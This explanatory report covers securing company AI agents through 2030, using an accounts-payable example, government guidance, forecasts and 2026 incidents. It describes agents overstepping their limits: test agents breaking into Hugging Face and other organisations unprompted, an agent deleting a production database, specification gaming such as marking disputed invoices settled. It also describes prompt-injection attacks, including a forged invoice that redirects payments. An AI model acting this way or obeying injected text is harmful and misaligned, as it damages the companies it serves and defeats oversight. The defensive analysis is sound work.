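# Preparing company security programmes now for the AI agent threats expected by 2030

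## How AI agents work inside a company and how they cause harm

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot uses the same kind of model, but its mistakes have no effect on other systems until a person acts on them. An agent acts on those systems directly, so its mistake may be an email already sent or a record already changed. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, shared files, source code and payment systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on other systems.

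The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives joint security advice from six government agencies in five countries. The other five agencies are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres (NCSC) of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and deals mainly with agents that rely on LLMs. It covers attacks on agents, weaknesses inside them, and harm from the agents' own behaviour.

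### An accounts-payable agent

Accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers, is a likely place for an agent because the work is repetitive and arrives as text. Suppose a manufacturer has an agent read suppliers' emails, check each invoice against the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), and prepare the payment. The agent enters the payee, account, amount and date in a queue, and a finance clerk releases the queued payments once a day. To avoid delays, the IT department has given the agent broad access.

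| | What the accounts-payable agent can do |
|---|---|
| Read | The supplier mailbox and its attachments; purchase orders and delivery records; the supplier file, including bank details |
| Change | The status of an invoice; entries in the supplier file; draft payments in the queue |
| Send | Email from the company's accounts-payable address, to any recipient |

Some of this access goes beyond what the task needs. Checking an invoice does not require the power to rewrite a supplier's bank details, and a query about an invoice need only go to the supplier who sent it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say such excess access is common, and give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The IT department neglected the principle of least privilege, which says that a person or program should get only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs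 it.

The table also gives the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with its access if it were compromised or made a mistake. For this agent, that includes the bank details of every supplier and the contents of the whole mailbox. In September 2026 the UK's NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

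### The cycle from goal to next step

Surapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model requests an action, ordinary software executes it, and the result feeds the next request. For one invoice it would run like this:

1. An email arrives and starts the agent, which has a goal that staff wrote in advance: match new invoices and prepare their payment.
2. The host program, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles a single text from the company's standing instructions, the goal and a description of each available tool. It passes this text to the model.
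3. The model returns a tool call, a request that makes another system read, write, send or run something. In this case the call names the mailbox tool and the message to open.
4. The host program executes the call with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves to a system who is asking. The mail system returns the message and the invoice.
5. The host program adds the result to the text and passes the whole back to the model, which produces the next call. The agent looks up the purchase order, then the delivery record, and then enters the draft payment. It stops when the model returns a closing message or when the host program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

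The model only produces text. Other software does the reading and writing it requests, so a company can place an authorisation check between a request and its execution. But every result becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step, so a sentence in a supplier's PDF reaches the model by the same route as the company's own instructions.

The host program draws on memory when it assembles the text. It may add notes from earlier tasks or documents from a company archive, so an old error or deception can affect later work. If the agent once saved a note that a supplier had changed banks, the note can influence payments to that supplier long after people have forgotten the email it came from. The host program uses credentials when it executes a call. Agents tend to accumulate credentials, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors count the keys to connected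 services among the sensitive material that makes agents attractive to attackers.

An agent may also pass part of its work to another agent. The accounts-payable agent could send scanned invoices to a sub-agent that extracts the figures, and some systems create sub-agents without human involvement. Delegation means passing limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Context can get lost in the process. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that summarises the user's request and a sub-agent that receives only part of it. In their example, the final tool call uses a credential that identifies the software but not the person who wanted the work done.

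Companies have long let programs log in to their systems through service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. An older invoice-matching script would have one and might read the same purchase orders as the agent, but its programmers fixed what it does with them. Unless the code has a flaw, nothing a supplier writes in an email can add a step to the script. An agent, by contrast, chooses its steps while it runs, partly based on text from outside, and it can do more whenever somebody connects a new tool, even if nobody changes its code. The six agencies still want companies to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, since agents run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats.

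### Three sources of harm

Agents can harm a company in three ways. An outsider may manipulate the company's agent, the agent may make a mistake or go beyond its task without any attacker involved, or an outsider may use other agents to attack the company.

Manipulation usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in what a model reads so that it acts for the attacker. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the instructions to the agent, for instance through a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent will read later during its work. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him for interview.

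David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, wrote that analysis in December 2025 to correct a comparison he often heard other security specialists make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL injection is an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through, say, a field on a web page. Database engines treat commands and data differently, so programmers can prevent the attack by forcing anything a visitor types to remain data. An LLM has no such division. It predicts the next fragment from the text so far, and any distinction it makes between an order and a quotation is learned and may be wrong. David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

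He prefers to compare the problem with the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The accounts-payable agent could become one through a single email. An outsider sends what looks like a regular supplier's invoice, with text telling the agent that the supplier's bank account has changed. The agent opens the message because that is its job. If the model takes the text for an instruction, its next tool call changes the account number in the supplier file, and the draft payment for the next genuine invoice lists the outsider's account. The clerk who releases the payments sees a familiar supplier, a correct amount and a matching purchase order. The outsider had no right to edit the supplier file and never logged in to anything. An employee without that right could try the same thing by asking the agent directly to make the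 change.

Narrower permissions at the start may not prevent this. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment, the agent passes the request but not the read-only limit to a finance sub-agent, and the payment tool accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. David C advises designers of agents that can call tools to assess the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to those tools. In the manufacturer's case, the attacker would have everything in the table.

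Wrong payments can also happen without an attacker. For example, a supplier might send an invoice and, two weeks later, a reminder with the same invoice in a different layout. The agent mistakes them for two debts and prepares two payments. Or a scan might be illegible, and the model makes up a plausible order number. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors explain that LLMs are prone to this because developers typically train them to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question exceeds their knowledge.

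Agents can exceed their task as well as fail at it. If the finance department sets a target that no invoice may stay open for more than thirty days, the agent could meet it by marking disputed invoices as settled. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports interim advice in which the UK centre warned that agents can pursue goals in unintended ways when an organisation has not clearly defined the goal or the acceptable means. Wide access makes the result worse. For example, IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at the software company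 PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups during a routine task.

US agencies make the same distinction between manipulation and error. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, notes that the practices treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, and so exclude them from the definition of a control incident. He considers this a blind spot for companies that may become victims. The distinction is still useful for choosing defences, because a filter for hostile emails will not catch an honest duplicate invoice, and a better-worded goal will not stop a forged one. Narrow access limits the damage in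 both cases.

Outsiders can use their own agents to attack a company that has none. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs that began as legitimate tools for testing a company's defences and that criminals now use to run automated attacks at low cost. The intelligence firm Infrawatch found 8,105 host machines running them, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks occurred. The UK's NCSC observed that the tools mostly exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Against the manufacturer, they would probe whatever it exposes to the internet, whether or not it had automated its invoices. Ordinary security measures can fix these weaknesses, but controls on a company's own agent do little against this threat by themselves.

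### What a valid credential proves

When the accounts-payable agent enters a draft payment, the accounting system checks the agent's token to establish who is making the request, a step called authentication. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether to allow the request. The token is equally valid whether the agent is paying a genuine invoice, following instructions planted by an outsider or paying the same bill twice.

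Surapani and colleagues write that a valid token proves that a request comes from known software, but not that the request suits the present task, the recipient or the kind of data involved. The usual permissions are too coarse to establish this. A permission to send email does not specify which recipients, what content or whose task it covers, and it may remain in force after the task is over.

A password does not prove that a clerk meant to make a payment, but the clerk ordinarily both chooses the action and holds the login. With an agent, one person sets the goal, a model selects the action, a host program holds the credential and another system receives the request. The credential does not show whether the request still matches what the person intended. The model cannot confirm this either, because its choice of action is what is in doubt. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a tool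 call as a proposal that something outside the model must allow or refuse.

### The five classes of risk in the joint guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort the risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They illustrate each class with a hypothetical scenario but do not estimate how often the risks occur, so the classes are more useful for inspecting a system than for ranking its dangers. The classes also overlap. They put the confused deputy under privilege and prompt injection under behaviour, but one hostile invoice can involve both.

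Privilege risks arise from the access an agent holds and from theft of its identity. In the agencies' scenario, which closely resembles the accounts-payable example, a procurement agent has broad rights over financial systems, email and contracts, and nobody reviews those rights after launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs attribute the activity to a trusted agent.

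Design and configuration risks come from how builders put a system together. For example, a customer-support agent checks permissions once at start-up and reuses the result. An attacker who has taken over a third-party scheduling component uses that outdated approval to reach account functions. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents, which the company had not adequately separated from the customer-support agent.

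The agencies group specification gaming, misread instructions, deceptive output and deliberate manipulation under behaviour. In their example, an agent installs software updates and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both and nothing checks whether this employee is allowed to order the deletion.

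Structural risks lie in the connections between agents, tools and outside services. For example, one agent might invent a result, the next might accept it as true, and a third might select a malicious tool that sends instructions back into the system. The whole system can fail even if no single component has a serious fault. In the accounts-payable case, a sub-agent that misplaces a decimal point when reading a scanned invoice could pass the wrong amount to every later step.

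Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. If several agents contribute to a faulty payment and each keeps only a partial log, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent introduced the error or which design decision allowed it. Rerunning the task may not help, because an agent can act differently when given the same prompt.

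## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 and the incidents so far

Most dated forecasts about AI agents and company security point to 2027, 2028 or 2029. Several come from the advisory company Gartner, others from the UK's NCSC, and one from the security chief of a software vendor. By early December 2026, some of the forecast threats had already appeared. Several of the intrusions came from agents that AI companies were only testing, a source of harm that the forecasters hardly mention.

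### Gartner's forecasts

In October 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse", by both outsiders and malicious insiders. The trade magazine Intelligent CXO repeated the prediction that December in *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back*. At a conference in June 2026 Gartner (2026) changed the claim, predicting that a quarter of breaches would "vector through agent-based attack surfaces" by 2028. It gave as reasons that companies manage the identities of their software poorly and lack access rules that take context into account.

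The two versions count different events. In 2024 Gartner explained that outsiders and disgruntled employees would create agents to do harm. If an attacker's own agent broke into an unpatched server, the breach would count under that version, even if the victim used no agents. Under the 2026 wording that breach probably would not count, but the theft of the accounts-payable agent's credential would. Gartner published no method, sample, count of past breaches or margin of error in either release, though the first refers clients to a separate report. Since Gartner gave the same 25% twenty months later under a different definition, the figure looks more like an expert's impression than a calculation.

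Another Gartner forecast at least has a baseline. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of enterprise generative AI applications would have five or more minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. Gartner attributes much of the increase to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, whose designers put ease of connection before security. The release does not define "minor" or "major", or explain how Gartner obtained the 2025 figures. The forecast counts applications, not companies, so a company with 40 typical applications could expect about six to have a major incident in 2029.

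In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that incidents involving custom-built AI applications would take up half of companies' incident response effort by 2028. Gartner reasons that most security teams lack clear processes for such incidents and so need longer to resolve them. The prediction could therefore come true even if the incidents remained fairly rare.

Gartner sells research and advice on these problems to the executives it addresses, and it announced the March and June forecasts at its own security conferences. The forecasts could still be right, but without seeing its method, nobody outside the company can tell whether 25% is more likely than 5% or 50%.

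### Immuta's prediction and the British assessments

In an October 2026 interview, Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, predicted that at least two major enterprises outside the AI sector would have a critical AI-related security or privacy incident within 18 months, or by about April 2028 (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). His reason was that companies in a hurry to compete and cut costs would deploy high-risk agents without adequate safeguards. Immuta sells software that controls access to data, so it would benefit if other companies shared his concern. Scott defined neither "major" nor "critical". Two cases would also be few among all the world's large companies, so the prediction could come true without agents becoming a common cause of breaches.

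The NCSC has no comparable product to sell, but it relies partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. It uses a fixed probability scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more intense. It expected attackers mainly to improve their existing techniques, and to exploit newly announced flaws even sooner, leaving companies less time to fix them. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved.

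In autumn 2026 the centre published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. Its public statements that year had already become more specific. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a speech in which the centre's chief executive said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, across critical national infrastructure. In November the centre judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The 2025 assessment had given only a "realistic possibility", a little under even odds, that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027. The two judgements concern different events, so the change in wording is only a rough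 guide to how much the centre's view has changed.

### What the UK's AI Security Institute has measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure what agents can do as attackers. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The network had weak defences, and its builders had deliberately included a route through it.

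AISI has also estimated how quickly these abilities are growing. It measures the length of cyber task that the best models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026 it had shortened the estimate to under five months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend. Over four years, doubling every eight months would multiply the length by 64, and doubling every five months would multiply it by almost 800. Forecasts for 2030 therefore depend heavily on the doubling time, and nobody knows whether either rate will last.

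The Last Ones was soon too easy, so AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Nobody planted an attack route through the network. Each model started without a login and had a single objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research area.

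Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation. AISI underestimated the models even though it had built the test and knew them well.

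Several features of the test made it easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the safeguards in OpenAI's public versions. No human or AI defenders watched the network, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. An error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The simulated company was also small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

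Other features of the test suggest that it may understate the threat. AISI thinks that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

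Help Net Security reports that Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. He based this forecast on AISI's finding that open-weight releases trail the leading models by four to six months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer enforce safeguards or watch for misuse. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025.

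### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that later caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. EchoLeak showed that this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, could work against a product that many companies already used. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

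Such demonstrations have become frequent. Within ten days in July 2026, four research teams broke agents in four different ways (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, and one attack poisoned an agent's memory.

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral used agents to enter Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. Its agents then got in through third-party business software in under twelve hours and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Cathedral reported the results through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic confirmed the access to a "limited set" of systems, said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the report, and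 accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral develops cyber operations for the US military and government, so the publicity serves its business. Anthropic's confirmation still makes the incident better evidence than a simulation, because it involved real defenders and exposed real data.

### Attacks that criminals and states carried out

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up credentials, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, and outsiders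 could verify little of its account. If the account is accurate, the campaign fits the NCSC's prediction from six months earlier that skilled people would automate parts of an attack and stay involved.

A year later, such tools had reached ordinary criminals. India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) described a financially motivated campaign that used publicly available AI attack tools against Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, the tools cut the time between first access and damage from several days to a few hours. Victims who had not fixed all their weaknesses were attacked again within days, sometimes on a larger scale.

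Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which interrupted services or compromised systems. IBTimes UK notes that the attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, and that AI made them faster and more persistent but gave them no new abilities.

There is less evidence about the most prominent British case. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to its online services, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled". CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that some services were still offline a week later. The government has not named the tools, methods or attackers, and is still investigating. It had found no evidence of lost customer data, and payments continued as normal.

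### Intrusions by agents under test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 agents took part during an evaluation of their cyber abilities and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued a goal in ways their makers had not intended. It conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

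The other laboratories blamed faulty test set-ups. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems and changed them, after an outside testing firm accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test environment. These faults explain how the models reached outside systems, but not why they continued once there.

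OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching some 50 petabytes of data for more, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face case the most severe so far. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions another case involving an Australian national health database. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody has established how many of these did any harm.

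Some of the victims had no connection with AI development. CERT-In said in October that several AI companies had voluntarily disclosed that their agents had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations, mostly in IT services and finance. The agents reached business records, including personal data, mostly by using credentials the victims had left exposed. The Indian Express reports that none of the organisations had noticed, and that they learned of the access only because the AI companies reviewed their own records. An official described the damage as relatively limited. The manufacturer with the accounts-payable agent could suffer a similar breach from another company's experiment, and its insurers or customers would hardly care that no criminal was involved.

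A company's own agents can also expose its secrets during routine work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that an engineer had asked to review software changes. In ten sessions over three weeks, it read a file containing production passwords and sent the contents to an external AI service. The report comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, and mentions no later misuse of the passwords. The damage from the deletion of PocketOS's database and backups is more certain.

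### Forecast threats and their state in December 2026

| Threat | Forecast | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to exploit known weaknesses faster and at greater scale | Almost certain by 2027 (NCSC) | Seen in the wild, in India and the UK |
| Agents carry out an advanced attack from start to finish without people | Unlikely before 2027 (NCSC) | Seen in a simulated network; laboratories' test agents have also entered real systems unprompted. No confirmed case by a criminal or state |
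| A quarter of breaches involve agents | By 2028 (Gartner, reworded by Gartner) | Individual cases seen; no published count to compare with the forecast |
| Hostile text makes a company's agent leak data or misuse its tools | Part of the expected rise in incidents to 2028 and 2029 (Gartner) | Demonstrated by researchers; no confirmed loss among the cases above |
| A company's own agent exposes or destroys data by mistake | Part of the same expected rise (Gartner) | Seen in the wild |
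| Critical AI-related incidents at two major enterprises outside the AI sector | By about April 2028 (Help Net Security) | No clear case among those above |
| AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely by 2028 (NCSC, in IBTimes UK) | Not seen |
| Open-weight models with attack abilities like Astra's | During 2027 (NCSC, in Help Net Security) | Not seen |

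The second row matters most for judging the forecasters. The NCSC's forecast was about deliberate attacks, so strictly speaking it still stands. But the NCSC expected skilled people to remain necessary, and agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. Those agents belonged to a leading laboratory and used its computing power, which few criminals could match in 2026.

### Reasons to expect slower change

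In the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations started through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote access services. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the centre received 1,831 reports, supported the victims in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. A year earlier, it had supported victims in 429 cases and classed 204 as nationally significant. Serious incidents therefore fell while AI models improved rapidly, although a change in reporting or classification could account for part of the fall. The period also ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC observed from September.

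An ability shown in a test may also take time to reach attackers. AISI points out that an attacker would need to get round the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a foothold in the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. Open-weight models would remove only the first of these obstacles. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile groups want, even as it makes them faster and more efficient. A manufacturer that holds little of interest to a foreign state would still have to worry mainly about fraud and extortion.

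The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes three plausible courses for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at about its recent pace, or it could accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Even if progress slows, the abilities that AISI has already measured would remain, and they could spread to more attackers as the models become cheaper and easier to obtain.

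## Identifying agents and narrowing their permissions

A company cannot limit an agent it does not know it has, so the work starts with an inventory. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 chief information security officers and other senior security executives, suggests that most companies lack a reliable one. Only 47% of respondents were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, while 46% said they could centrally control what those agents reach and 45% said they could authorise what an individual agent does. On each measure, fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

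Okta sells identity software, and its report recommends one of its own products for managing agents, so the findings suit its business. The respondents also rated their own companies, and nobody checked whether those who claimed to know every agent were right. A third of the respondents worked in the UK and a quarter in Japan, so the averages may not fit other countries. The answers about current practice are more convincing, because security chiefs have little reason to exaggerate their shortcomings. At 21% of the organisations, agents run on shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, and 20% leave the matter to whichever team deployed the agent.

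Okta also reports that half of the companies with "advanced" governance can revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% of all respondents. But it defined advanced companies as those with automated, real-time access controls, so the result partly follows from the definition.

### What the inventory records

Employees get accounts when they join and lose them when they leave, and the personnel department usually starts both steps. Agents have no such process. Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, told PCQuest that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system. He recommends reconciliation, an older technique in which the security team compares the accounts and permissions inside each application with the central record and investigates every difference.

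The manufacturer could start by exporting the service accounts, access keys and third-party connections from its mail, accounting and purchasing systems and tracing each one to a person. That would miss an agent running on an employee's laptop under the employee's own login, since the agent has no separate account. To find such agents, the security team would have to look for machines that contact AI services and ask employees what they use. Employees are more likely to answer if they can get a tool approved quickly. Okta warns that blocking unapproved tools without offering an alternative makes their use even harder to see.

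An inventory entry for the accounts-payable agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments |
| Tools | Read the supplier mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier file; draft a payment; reply to the supplier who sent an invoice |
| Data | Invoices, prices and suppliers' bank details; no payroll or customer data |
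| Credentials | The agent's own identity; tokens that last ten minutes; no stored passwords |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews the entry |

This agent can do less than the one the IT department first set up, which could edit the supplier file and write to any address. Recording an agent's purpose beside its tools exposes such unneeded permissions. The owner has to be a person, because somebody must answer for the agent and decide whether it is still needed. Matt Immler, a regional security chief at Okta, says companies should also define which decisions an agent may make, according to SC Media.

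Such a list soon goes out of date. Somebody connects another tool, the owner changes jobs, a software supplier adds an agent to a product the company already uses, or a main agent creates sub-agents that exist for a few minutes. A yearly survey can't keep up with these changes. Making the entry a condition of access works better. The identity system then issues no credentials to an unregistered agent and stops issuing them when an entry expires. If an owner forgets to renew, the agent will stop working and colleagues who rely on it will soon complain. The rule has no effect on agents that use an employee's login, which is one reason to forbid that practice.

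### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in with an employee's account, a service account that several programs share, or its own identity. The choice determines what the company can find out after an incident and how much it must shut down to stop one.

| Identity | What the logs show | What happens when the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's login | The employee's name, whether she or the agent acted | The employee loses access too |
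| A shared service account | The account's name, but not which program used it | Every program that shares the account stops |
| The agent's own identity | The agent's name, and with delegation also the person it acted for | Only that agent stops |

A company that shares one account among eight scripts and an agent will hesitate to disable that account during an incident, because payments, stock updates and reports might all stop. An employee's login has the further drawback of giving the agent all her permissions, including those unrelated to invoices. One in four of Okta's respondents said they treat agents exactly like human identities.

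An agent with its own identity can still become a confused deputy. If it has standing access to all suppliers' bank details, a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see them could ask the agent for them. The supplier system would check the agent's rights, not the worker's, and return the data. The company therefore needs to know which agent is making a request and for whom. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how an agent can get authority from a user who delegates it or from the company, which issues it to the agent's own identity. A delegated token can combine the two.

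### A short-lived token, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program get limited access to another without receiving anyone's password. In an extension called token exchange, a program exchanges one token for another, which can carry fewer permissions. Workload identity lets a running program prove which program it is, much as a login identifies a person. One way to provide it is with SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that checks a program before issuing it one.

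An agent that starts whenever an email arrives has no logged-in user, so the company has to decide whose authority it uses. Suppose that a finance clerk now starts the invoice run each morning. The agent could then obtain access to the accounting system as follows:

1. The clerk logs in through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, and starts the run. The host program receives a signed statement of who she is.
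2. SPIRE checks which program is running and on which machine, and issues it a certificate that soon expires. The program needs no stored password.
3. The host program presents both proofs to an authorisation server, which issues tokens. It asks for permission to draft payments in the accounting system.
4. The authorisation server compares the request with the clerk's rights and with the most this agent may ever do. If both cover it, the server issues a token that names the clerk, the agent, the accounting system and the permission, and that expires in ten minutes.
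5. When the model requests a draft payment, the host program attaches the token. The token never enters the model's text, so a hostile email cannot get the model to reveal it.
6. The accounting system verifies the signature and the expiry time, and makes sure that the token is meant for it and includes the permission. To read a purchase order, the host program must obtain a different token.

A thief who copied this token could draft payments for up to ten minutes but could not read the mailbox. A short lifetime also helps when the company disables an agent, because many systems verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Those systems would accept the token until it expired, which might be months later for an old-fashioned access key. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published final guidelines on protecting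 such tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many companies will connect their agents through the Model Context Protocol, whose July revision covers part of this process. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that communicate over the web should follow its rules if they use authorisation, while programs on the same machine should take their credentials from the local environment. A company can't assume that a server checks authorisation just because it uses the protocol.

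For those that do follow the rules, the strictest requirements limit where a token may go. The agent's side must name the server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. If the server needs data from another service, it must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that if a server accepts tokens meant for other systems, an attacker can use access to one system to gain access to another. According to the protocol's list of changes, the July revision also forbids the agent's side from reusing its own login credentials with a different authorisation server.

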